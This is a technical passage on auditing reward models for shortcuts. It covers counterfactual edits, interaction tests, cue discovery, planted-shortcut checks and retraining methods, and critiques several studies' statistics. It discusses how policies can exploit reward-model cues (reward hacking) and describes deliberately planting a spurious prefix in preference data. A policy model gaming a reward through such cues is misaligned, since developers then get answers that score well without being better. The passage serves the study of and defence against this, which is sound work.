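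Counting only flips would have missed this problem, because a chosen response stays ahead of its rival whether its score rises or drops slightly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their categories do not separate the two cases. A tester should therefore record the signed shift for every quality edit. The tester should also have people confirm that the edited answer is worse, because a failed edit would make a good model look insensitive.

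*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose which qualities to edit. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the attributes that determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as factuality and relevance. A language model then improves or degrades one attribute at a time while changing as little else as possible. The researchers used the edited answers to train reward models, but the same edits can be used in a test.

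Crome divides attributes into causal ones, C(A), and spurious ones, and assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal ones:

R*(Q, A) = f(Q, C(A))

The Crome paper gives length and formatting as examples of spurious attributes, but it also warns that changing a spurious attribute can change a causal one, and vice versa. If bullets make a recipe clearer and clarity is a causal attribute, removing the bullets lowers the true reward even under Crome's own assumption. A tester who classifies formatting as spurious before the test is assuming what they are trying to find out.

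Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and trains the model to score them equally. A tester could similarly score the bulleted and prose versions of the basil answer as replies to "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" Neither version answers that question, so the bullets cannot help the reader. If the bulleted version still scores 1.0 higher, the bonus does not depend on the list being useful. A small difference would be weaker evidence, since the model may give every irrelevant answer nearly the same low score.

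### Weighing a cue against a factual error

Comparing the shift from a cue with the shift from an error is most informative when readers judge the same edits. In an invented test on recipes, the placebo shift is close to zero and the other results are as follows:

| Edit to the original answer | Model's average shift | Readers who prefer the original | Shift that would match the readers |
|---|---|---|---|
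| Numbered steps turned into prose | −0.6 | 62% | −0.49 |
| One small factual error added | −0.4 | 80% | −1.39 |
| One serious factual error added | −1.5 | 95% | −2.94 |

The model lowers the score more for losing the steps than for a small error. Dividing the first shift by the second gives the value the model puts on numbered steps, measured in small errors:

- model: 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5
- readers: 0.49 / 1.39 = 0.35

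The model would score a response higher if it gained numbered steps and one extra small error, but readers would prefer the original. The model's score scale cancels out in the ratio of the two score shifts, so the ratio also works for comparing two reward models.

The ratio cannot show which of the two shifts is wrong. If the scores are on the right scale, the last column suggests that the model rewards the steps only slightly more than readers value them, but penalizes the small error less than a third as much as it should. Reducing its response to formatting would then correct the smaller fault, and the developer would do better to train it to recognize errors.

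The readers in this test need to know where the errors are. Otherwise some will miss them, and the share who prefer the original will be too low. A tester can have an expert mark the errors first, then ask readers which answer they would rather have received.

### Reaching a verdict

Six steps help decide whether to call a large shift a shortcut.

1. Ask whether the cue could affect a reader at all. A random username at the end of a prompt could not, so any consistent dependence on it is a fault. It counts as a shortcut only if the cue also predicted preference in the training data, and otherwise it is fragility.
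2. If the cue could affect readers, collect votes on the edited pairs, separately for each kind of prompt. Use enough voters to tell a 60% preference from an even split.
3. Convert the individual votes into the shift they would justify and compare it with the model's. A model whose shift is close to that figure for every kind of prompt is doing what its training asked of it.
4. Test the cue where it should not help, for instance by adding lists to condolence letters or confidence to wrong answers. A bonus that persists there is the best evidence of a shortcut.
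5. Compare the cue with errors of known severity. If the model undervalues the errors, report that as a separate fault.
6. For cues that may mislead readers themselves, such as flattery and confidence, check the votes against expert judgements or outcomes.

Some cases remain open after all six steps. Experts and novices may disagree, for example about jargon. Unless the prompt indicates who is asking, a single score cannot suit both groups, and the developer has to choose whom the model should serve. Votes and outcomes may also conflict. If flattering feedback leads some students to keep practising and others to stop checking their work, no experiment can determine how much weight to give each effect.

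In other cases, the edit changes more than the feature being tested. When testing length, for example, the tester can report how the model responds to padding and to a fuller answer, but cannot isolate the effect of length in ordinary responses.

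## When a small shift does not clear the model

A reward model that gives every response the same score shows no shift under any edit, so an edit that changes the response's quality is enough to expose it. It is harder to catch a model that judges content sensibly but also relies on a cue the test misses.

### Cues that stand in for each other

Suppose a reward model adds one point if a response is long or formatted, and nothing extra if it is both. For an answer whose content is worth 1.0, the four versions score:

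| | Formatted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| **Long** | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Short** | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Removing the formatting from the long, formatted version does not change the reward, and neither does shortening the text. Someone who ran only these two single-cue tests would therefore conclude that the model ignores both cues, but removing both together lowers the reward by the full point.

A two-by-two design scores all four versions and computes the interaction, which is how much the effect of one cue depends on the other:

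interaction = (long formatted − long plain) − (short formatted − short plain) = 0 − 1.0 = −1.0

A negative interaction means the cues can replace each other. The table compares this model with one that gives the point only when both cues are present and one that gives half a point for each cue.

| The model rewards | Remove formatting from the long, formatted version | Remove both cues | Add formatting to the short, plain version | Interaction |
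|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Only both together | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Each cue separately | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 | 0 |

Editing in both directions can also expose the problem when removing cues alone shows little effect. Suppose that of 1,000 responses, 450 are long and formatted, 450 are short and plain, and 50 each have only one of the cues. Under the "either cue" model, removing formatting lowers the score by one point in only 50 of the 500 formatted responses, so the ATT is 0.1. Adding formatting raises it by one point in 450 of the 500 unformatted responses, so the ATU is 0.9.

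In a two-by-two test, the long, formatted version should also go through the rewriter, or side effects will be counted as part of the interaction. The interaction combines four scores, while a single-cue shift combines two. If each score has independent noise of the same size, estimating the interaction as precisely as a single-cue shift takes twice as many responses.

The full design soon becomes impractical because k cues give 2^k versions of each response, which is 32 for five cues and 1,024 for ten. Removing ten cues singly and in every pair takes 55 edits per response. A smaller screen removes each cue singly and then all ten together, which takes 11 edits. If removing all ten moves the score much more than the sum of the single shifts, some of the cues probably overlap, and the tester can look for them by removing half the cues at a time. The screen can miss overlapping cues if other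 interactions offset them, and removing ten cues from a response is likely to damage its content.

Redundancy also complicates repairs. If a developer removed only the length bonus from the "either cue" model, a policy could still earn the same point with formatting. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues more generally that mitigating one bias at a time redirects optimization pressure.

Removing several cues at once can give results that are hard to interpret, as Ravuru and Srivastava found with classifiers that detect toxic online comments. Removing interjections along with any other suspect cues in the same comment lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 24 points. Removing only the interjections had no significant effect (p = 0.068). BERT may use interjections in combination with other cues, or the other cues, such as insults, may account for the whole drop. To find out, the tester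 would also need versions of the comments with only the other cues removed.

### Effects that vary and edits that are too weak

When opposite effects cancel in the average, as with the recipes and condolence letters, the shifts still vary more than the placebo's, but the difference can be hard to detect. Suppose placebo shifts have a standard deviation of 1, and the cue adds 0.5 to half the responses and subtracts 0.5 from the rest. The average effect is zero, while the standard deviation rises to √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12. With 400 responses per edit, that increase is only about two standard errors. The tester can read the responses with the largest shifts in each direction and guess what distinguishes the two groups, but should check the guess on new responses.

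A cue may also matter in one dataset and hardly at all in another. For this reason, *BiasReducer* (2026) chooses which attributes to correct in a reward model separately for each dataset, using only the responses and their scores. Passing a test on everyday chat therefore does not establish that a model would also pass on legal questions.

Failed edits pull the average shift towards zero, and partial edits can hide an effect completely. Suppose a model adds a point to any response with at least three bullets. Cutting a list from 12 bullets to six would leave the score unchanged. Scoring versions with 12, six, three, one and no bullets would show the drop between three and one.

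### Finding cues before testing them

The tests so far cover only cues that somebody thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, first searches for cues and then verifies them by editing. Its main trial used classifiers that decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

1. **Propose.** A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each with a line of code that detects it. This produced 625 candidates.
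2. **Clean up.** The pipeline merges duplicates, and language models check and repair the code. This left 172.
3. **Correlate.** The code runs on labelled examples. A pattern survives if it predicts a label, after a correction for multiple tests, and does so again on held-out examples. The ten best went forward.
4. **Screen the model.** The pipeline looks at examples where the cue is present but points to the wrong label. If the classifier predicts that label more often there than when the cue is absent, the cue goes forward. All ten did.
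5. **Edit.** A rewriter removes the cue and preserves the correct label. The cue counts as exploited if the predicted probability of its label falls significantly and by more than 3 percentage points.

Ravuru and Srivastava verified nine of the ten cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. The cues included word overlap, negation, and a second sentence more than 1.5 times as long as the first. RoBERTa did not rely on three of the cues that BERT used, although both learned from the same data.

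The cue that failed on both models was "always" or a similar word in the first sentence and "never" or a similar word in the second. It had the strongest link to its label of all ten cues, with the odds of a contradiction ten times as high when it was present. The researchers take its failure as evidence that a strong correlation need not mean reliance. But removing the cue lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the cues they verified. It appears in only 1% of contradictions, or about 17 in the balanced sample of 5,000 examples used for discovery, so the test may have been too small. Showing that a model does not meaningfully rely on the cue would take an equivalence test.

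On the toxicity data, UNMASK's search found cues that a simpler method missed. The simpler method ranked single words by their association with toxicity and returned ten insults. Six of UNMASK's ten patterns contained religious, racial or sexual-orientation terms, and removing them lowered BERT's predicted toxicity by 43 to 52 points.

As a control, the researchers ran the pipeline on sentiment classifiers, where the leading cues were words like "stupid" and "superb". None of the 13 cues they could test counted as exploited. They expected this, because such words express the sentiment the classifier should detect. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so an edited review could still be full of other negative words. The classifiers may well depend on negative words as a group, even though they did not depend on particular words.

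### What transfers to reward models

For RewardBench 2, Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the first three steps. Apologetic refusals almost perfectly separated chosen from rejected responses in the safety subset, with an odds ratio of 161. In the subset for precise instruction following, none of 95 candidates survived. These results are correlations in a benchmark, and the researchers tested no reward model on them, although the paper describes them as recovering known reward-model biases. Refusing may also be the right answer to a harmful request.

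Most of the procedure should carry over. The code can compare the two responses in a pair, for example by checking which has more bullet points. The screening step can use pairs where only the rejected response has the cue and test whether the reward model misranks them unusually often. The last step becomes an ordinary margin shift.

The assumption that the cue is irrelevant does not carry over from entailment to reward models. Sharing many words does not make one sentence follow from another, but bullets can make an answer better, so a cue verified on a reward model still needs the comparison with readers. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that their one-line programs cannot capture biases of topic and style.

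*RewardExplainer* avoids that restriction by describing cues in ordinary language. A language model receives two responses, along with which one the reward model scored higher, and proposes behaviours that might explain the difference. A rewriter adds each behaviour to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. A proposal passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it. Across three reward models, 35–38% of GPT-4o's proposals passed. Models trained on the results of such edits reached 38–48%.

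Those rates need a baseline. If any movement in the right direction counts, random and independent shifts would pass both edits 25% of the time. Running the same edits with behaviours unrelated to the difference would give a better baseline. Requiring both edits to succeed also discards redundant cues. If the higher-scored response is long and formatted, the "either cue" model's score won't change when only one of those cues is removed.

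*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model itself to guide the search for its failures, on the grounds that different models fail on different examples. The differences between BERT and RoBERTa support that choice.

### Looking inside the model

A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used such features to study preferences that flip under small edits. The researchers found the words each score was most sensitive to, had GPT-4o rephrase them, and repeated this until the preference flipped. They then trained a small classifier to tell the flipped pairs from the originals.

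For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on harmlessness pairs, the classifier was right 50.9% of the time using the raw internal state and 94.6% using the autoencoder's features. The features clearly carry information about the edits, but the classifier was distinguishing edited from unedited text, so it may partly have learned to recognize GPT-4o's phrasing. A more informative test would compare paraphrases that flipped the preference with paraphrases that didn't.

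This method finds the features behind flips the tester already knows how to cause, but it does not identify new cues by itself. The researchers can trace the features back to words, which worked well for phrases they had inserted but less well for paraphrases, where the changes are scattered.

Searching for sensitive words is useful because a random paraphrase may not change them, but the resulting edits need the same content checks as any others. In the paper's example, a considerate reply to someone who drinks when stressed is changed to begin "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", and the edited reply may deserve a lower score.

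### Shortcuts that edits to presentation cannot reach

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts without editing any responses. They trained the same small reward model, based on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. The researchers then computed:

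counterfactual memorization = average probability of ranking the pair correctly when it was in the training data − the same average when it was not

A pair with averages of 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.5, so the model ranks it correctly mainly because it was trained on that pair. Finally, the researchers asked which properties of the pairs predict these numbers.

In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors was which model wrote the response. The reward models gave higher scores to the output of certain language models, roughly the ones people preferred. When a person had chosen a response from an unpopular model, the reward models did much worse if that pair was not in their training data.

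A writer's identity shows in many small habits, so changing one cue does little to disguise it. A double rewrite hides any bonus for the original writer's style, because the bonus cancels out along with the side effects of rewriting. A tester could instead have several language models restate the same answer, check that the content survived, and compare the scores. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest leaving one model's responses out of the training data and using them for evaluation. *One Bias After Another* also reports biases towards model-specific styles in a study of five high-quality reward models, so the problem is probably not confined to small ones.

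In the second dataset, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in this group's English or choice of topics, and conclude that the models memorize the group through its prompts and preferences. Comparing accuracy across groups of held-out users could reveal this memorization, but editing responses could not.

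An ordinary perturbation test may also understate reliance on length if it uses training pairs. The reward models in the study relied on length more for unseen pairs than for training pairs, where they had memorized many of the exceptions. The researchers stress that these are all associations, and each pair's unseen average comes from only five models.

Some dependencies concern the values a response expresses. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared ten open reward models and found that those built on Llama favoured "agency" (roughly, getting things done), while those built on Gemma favoured "communion" (roughly, connecting with others). These biases come from the base model, so they are not shortcuts learned from preference data. Still, a reward model could pass every test of length, format and tone and have a strong bias of this kind.

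### Planting a shortcut to check the test

If a test finds no shortcut, the tester needs to know whether the test would have detected one that was there. One way to check is to train a reward model with a known shortcut and run the test on it.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut to evaluate their training method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. In the training data, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They call this sycophantic phrasing, though it signals compliance more than flattery. They also started from a language model that they had trained to use the prefix. In the test data, 30% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones had the prefix, so it no longer predicted preference.

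On test pairs from the same source as the training data, a standard reward model was 59.2% accurate, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested without the prefix. Yang and colleagues' method lost only 1.7 points.

The prefix's direct effect on test judgments cannot explain all of the standard model's 11.4-point loss of accuracy. If the prefixes were placed independently, exactly one response had the prefix in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of test pairs, and it was equally often the chosen and the rejected one. If the prefix had decided all of those pairs, accuracy on them would have been 50%, and the overall loss would have been 0.42 × (70.6 − 50) = 8.7 points. The model must also have become worse at judging content, perhaps because the prefix already identified so many chosen responses in training. A one-sided edit would separate the two effects, but the paper does not report one.

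The training proportions determine how large a shift such an edit should produce. With independent placement, only the chosen response has the prefix in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of training pairs, and only the rejected response has it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, a ratio of 16 to 1. A model that learned this ratio perfectly would add ln(16) = 2.77 to the reward of any response with the prefix.

To measure a detection rate, the tester trains several reward models with the planted shortcut and counts how many the test flags. The tester also needs control models trained with the prefix equally common on both sides. The table gives the expected rates if the models learn the shortcut perfectly, individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1, and the test is two-sided at the 5% level.

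| Prefix on chosen / rejected responses | Expected bonus | Detection rate, 100 responses | Detection rate, 400 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 2.77 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 55% / 45% | 0.40 | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 52% / 48% | 0.16 | 36% | 89% |
| 50% / 50% (control) | 0 | 5% | 5% |

A test is flawed if it misses even a few models that learned the 80/20 shortcut. The tester can check whether a model learned it by deleting the prefix with a fixed rule, which changes nothing else. If deletion lowers the score by 2.5 but the full procedure, with its rewriter and content checks, finds a drop of only 1.0, the procedure misses most of the effect. If deletion doesn't change the score, the model never learned the shortcut and does not count as a miss.

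Weaker shortcuts are more useful for finding the limits of a test, since almost any procedure should catch the 80/20 version. Testing more models would also help, because flagging 20 out of 20 shows, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is above 86%.

The tester can use the same approach to check for redundancy by planting a prefix and a closing phrase that always appear together, on 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses. The data determine their combined bonus, 2.77, but not how the model divides it between them. Removing one might therefore lower the reward by anywhere from 0 to 2.77, while removing both should lower it by the full 2.77.

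A fixed prefix is among the easiest cues to detect, so before trusting a test of tone, the tester should plant a tonal cue in the preference data, for instance by having a rewriter make 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones sound more confident.

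## Whether the scores predict better models

A developer who finds a shortcut will usually want to train it out of the reward model. To tell whether this worked, the developer needs to check whether the retrained model ranks responses better and whether a policy trained on it writes better answers, because lower sensitivity alone does not show either.

### Giving sensitive pairs less weight

DynaCF's sensitivity score combines the margin shifts and flips for one training pair. Liu and colleagues use it to decide how much the pair counts, multiplying its usual loss by a weight:

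w = max(0.1, 1 − γ × s)

Here s is the sensitivity score, and γ, which is 1.0 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the correction. A pair with a score of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.7, and pairs with a score of 0.9 or more get 0.1. The first 5% of training steps use the ordinary loss. After that, the program recomputes the scores as the model learns, which causes most of the method's 12–13% overhead.

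DynaCF raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters by 8.7 points in RM-Bench's hard condition. A model with 8 billion parameters gained 4.6 points, going from 49.8% to 54.4%. The larger model also gained less in the normal condition, where its accuracy rose by 1.4 points, and on RewardBench 2, where its score rose from 67.9 to 68.0.

The timing of the sensitivity scores made a large difference for the smaller model:

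| When the program computes the scores | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Once, before training | 38.5 | 66.4 |
| Once, after the warm-up | 40.2 | 67.7 |
| Every 20% of training | 44.1 | 70.6 |
| Every 5% of training | 48.4 | 72.6 |
| Throughout training | 50.0 | 73.1 |

Scores computed before training did worse than no reweighting. Liu and colleagues explain that the model has not yet formed the preferences whose weaknesses the edits should expose, so the weights reduce the influence of the wrong pairs. Results improved steadily with more frequent updates, which makes it less likely that the final result was a lucky run, although they report no repeated runs.

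They also report no control that randomly shuffles the weights among the pairs in each batch. Lower weights shrink the total loss as well as changing which pairs matter most, and weaker training might help by itself. If a model trained with shuffled weights also reached 73.1, the sensitivity scores would have contributed nothing. The weights computed before training are a partial substitute for this control, since they come from a model that has learned no preferences, and they made the trained model worse. But the scores from before training may have had a different scale, which would change the sizes of the weights as well as which pairs received them.

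Even a shuffled control would not rule out another explanation. DynaCF's flip indicator also counts pairs that the model already ranked wrongly, so these pairs lose weight even if the edit changes nothing. Some are probably mislabelled, and giving them less weight could improve a reward model without making it less reliant on shortcuts. A second control could lower the weight of misranked pairs using only their original margins.

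DynaCF uses the edited responses only to set the weights. When Liu and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the edited chosen response to the rejected one, the overall score fell from 73.1 to 72.6, or to 71.8 with a stronger version. An edit that deletes a useful warning does limited damage if it only lowers one pair's weight, but it does more if the model also learns to prefer the answer without the warning to the rejected one.

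### Scoring paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues train on edited text directly. Their data have a rating for each response, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct writes a paraphrase ỹ of each response y. The training loss is

(R(x, y) − rating)² + α × (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

The first term pulls the score towards the rating. The second penalizes any difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase, with a weight α of 10. If the rating and the response's score are both 3 and the paraphrase scores 2.5, the second term adds 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 to the loss. The researchers also trained a model that treats the paraphrase as another response with the same rating. In this example, the paraphrase would then add only 0.25 to the loss. This method reduced the accuracy drops less than the penalty did.

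The table compares ordinary training with the paraphrase penalty on the original RewardBench pairs and on the transformed pairs of reWordBench.

| Subset | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on transformed pairs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
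| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The drop in accuracy shrank in every subset, but accuracy on the original pairs also fell. In three subsets the drop shrank by more than the original accuracy fell, so the model ranked transformed pairs more accurately than before. In the safety subset the drop shrank by 3.4 points while original accuracy fell by 5.7, so the model that scored as more robust was less accurate on both the original and the transformed pairs.

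The drop in accuracy is a misleading target because a less accurate model has less accuracy to lose. If the transformations reversed preferences at random, a drop of 9.2 points from 84.6% would mean that they reversed about 13% of preferences. Reversing the same 13% would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 78.9% by only 7.7 points. On that assumption, the lower starting accuracy alone accounts for 1.5 of the 3.4 points of apparent improvement in safety.

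Wu and colleagues suggest that safety lagged because the training data contain no explicit safety examples. They add that the data contain no explicit code or mathematics either, yet the reasoning subset improved.

In Chat Hard, the accuracy drop for paraphrased pairs barely changed (6.6 to 6.4 points), while the drop for the other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. In reasoning, the drop rose slightly for paraphrased pairs (4.9 to 5.5) and fell for the other transformations (21.9 to 16.6). This may be because the benchmark paraphrases both the prompt and the response, while the training data paraphrase only the response. The penalty seems to have taught the model something broader than ignoring rewording.

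### Teaching the model to reject a cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained reward models to reject the cues. For each cue, they took training pairs in which neither response contained it and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per cue. For list structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary examples.

Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and average RewardBench scores hardly changed. The average hides large differences between cues:

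| Cue | Change in skew rate | Change in disagreement | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for list structure and flattery to overcorrection. The models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often, so pushing both rates down moved them away from human preferences. The intervals are too wide to confirm either increase. (They treat the results before and after retraining as separate samples, although both come from the same pairs, so a paired analysis might narrow them.)

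The training data makes overcorrection predictable. In every edited pair, only the rejected response has the cue, so a model could rank all the edited list-structure pairs correctly by penalizing every list, which is a shortcut in the opposite direction. GPT-4o also rewrote only the rejected responses, so the model could learn that GPT-4o's phrasing marks the worse answer. Passing the chosen responses through a placebo edit would remove that clue, and adding the cue to some chosen responses would keep it from appearing only in rejected ones.

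The length result is a reason not to use the skew rate as the measure of success. Retraining moved the models more than halfway from their original rate of 60.1% towards the human rate of 33.7%, but disagreement on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points. The models preferred the longer version less often without becoming much better at predicting when people would prefer it.

### Adding quality edits

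Crome trains on quality edits as well as on pairs that should tie because both answers go with an unrelated question. For the tied pairs, Srivastava and colleagues minimize

−½ × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. This loss is smallest when d is zero, and it rises equally in both directions, so it does not push the model to penalize whichever cue one answer happens to have.

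In one set of experiments, the researchers used the open model Gemma-3-27B to write the edits. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method of augmenting preference data. All three reward models started from Gemma-2-9B.

| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

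Crome's accuracy on transformed pairs is 7.9 points higher than that of ordinary training. Higher accuracy on the original pairs accounts for 4.5 of those points, and a smaller drop after transformation accounts for the other 3.4. Crome's advantage over RRM comes almost entirely from higher accuracy on the original pairs, so a developer who looked only at the drop would see almost no difference between the two. The paraphrase penalty, by contrast, reduced the drop but lowered accuracy on the original pairs.

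Crome's advantage in the same experiment came mainly from safety and reasoning. It scored lower than RRM on Chat Hard (68.8% versus 72.0%).

### From reward model to policy

Wu and colleagues tested whether lower sensitivity leads to better answers, which would be the best reason to reduce it. They used best-of-N sampling with 64 responses per prompt, and also fine-tuned a policy on responses selected this way. The reward model with the paraphrase penalty won up to 59% of comparisons against the ordinary one, despite being less accurate on every subset of the original RewardBench. Choosing by benchmark accuracy would therefore have meant picking the wrong model. One reason may be that picking the best of 64 favours any response whose unusual wording earns an undeservedly high score. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the training paraphrases, and human judges would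 have given stronger evidence.

Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. With four candidates per prompt, Crome's choice won 28.1% of the time and the ordinary reward model's choice won 13.9%, with the rest tied. With 32 candidates, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Crome won 67% of the decided comparisons in both cases, so its larger lead with 32 candidates comes from fewer ties. Ties were probably rarer because two reward models are less likely to pick the same response from a longer list.

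Zang and colleagues tested whether their audit results were related to the results of later training. They chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and used each to train two policies from the same Llama3-8B model. One policy was trained under ordinary conditions, and the other with untidy prompts and instructions to write in the styles the audit had tested. GPT-4o then compared the two policies, with instructions to ignore style. The riskier the reward model, the less often the policy trained under perturbed conditions won, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

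That figure overstates how precisely the audit predicts the outcome, because the researchers selected models from the two extremes. If every low-risk model beat every high-risk one and the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average −0.76. The comparison also measures stability instead of quality. A reward model that produced two equally bad policies would get a win rate of about 50% and look safe. Because the training used the same kinds of perturbation as the audit, the result does not show that sensitivity to these edits predicts exploitation of other cues.

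In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) connect measured flips to a policy more directly. They started with about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write versions of each response that differed in length but not in content. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of these versions reversed a reference model's preference, and 47% of pairs met this threshold.

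For each biased pair, they cut the longer response to the length of its rival and trained the reward model to prefer the rival. The label for that new pair comes from the reference model's flip, not from a person. They also added pairs of equal length in which one response had worse content. Finally, they used the reward models in reinforcement learning and compared the resulting policies with Llama-2-7B-chat:

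| Policy | Average length | Win rate | Estimated win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| Original reward model | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| ODIN reward model | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Retrained reward model | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

ODIN is an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for content and length. Its policy wrote even shorter answers than the retrained model's policy but won far less often, so short answers alone do not explain the improvement.

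The reward models' own results are harder to interpret. Among pairs where people preferred a clearly shorter answer, the original model was right 24.9% of the time and the retrained one 49.3%. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 48.6% for the original and 50.6% for the retrained model. The retrained model had lost most of its preference for length, but it ranked answers on these benchmarks no better than chance. It may have been better at ranking the policy's own answers, which the benchmarks do not contain.

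The first two rows of the table also fit poorly with the idea that measured length bias predicts reward hacking. The original reward model strongly favoured long answers, yet the policy trained on it wrote answers of almost the same length as before. The policy trained on the retrained reward model, which should have been close to neutral on length, wrote answers 45% shorter. The study is therefore good evidence that retraining a reward model on flipped pairs changes the policy, but weak evidence that the flip rate predicts what a policy will exploit.

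Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) also report in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that training a reward model for invariance made the resulting policies depend less on shortcuts.

### Testing with edits the model has not seen

Once a developer trains on a set of edits, a smaller shift under those edits no longer shows that the model has stopped using the cue. Suppose a reward model adds 1.0 for any list. The developer strips the dashes from bulleted answers and trains the model to score both versions alike. Afterwards, removing dashes lowers the score by only 0.1, but turning numbered steps into prose still lowers it by 0.9. The original test would show a 90% smaller shift, but a policy could still get most of the old bonus by numbering its points.

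The reward model can also learn to recognize the rewriter's style. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o with the same instructions to add cues to both the training and test pairs. Their models may therefore have learned to reject jargon as GPT-4o writes it, and the fall in disagreement might be smaller for jargon written by people. RM-Bench is a somewhat harder test for DynaCF, because DynaCF's training edits came from fixed rules and the benchmark's styles came from GPT-4o. However, length and formatting are the main cues in both.

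Wu and colleagues' design is stronger because they trained on paraphrases and tested on other changes, such as typos, extra quotation marks and altered code. Crome's training included none of reWordBench's transformations. Srivastava and colleagues reproduced 23 of these transformations, and the version of Crome with edits by Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the comparison models on 21 of them.

A developer can hold out edits by cue, by rewriter or by type of prompt. Holding out the rewriter shows whether the model learned one system's phrasing, and holding out a related cue shows whether the bonus has moved to that cue. A developer who chooses a training method by its score on one benchmark should also test it on another, because the best method can differ between them. Srivastava and colleagues compared several kinds of tied pairs and found that unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench,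 the best method was to rewrite the worse answer so that its content matched the better one.

The held-out set should also include quality edits. If adding a factual error lowered the score by 1.4 before retraining but by only 0.5 afterwards, and the spread of margins is unchanged, the model has become less sensitive to content as well as style.
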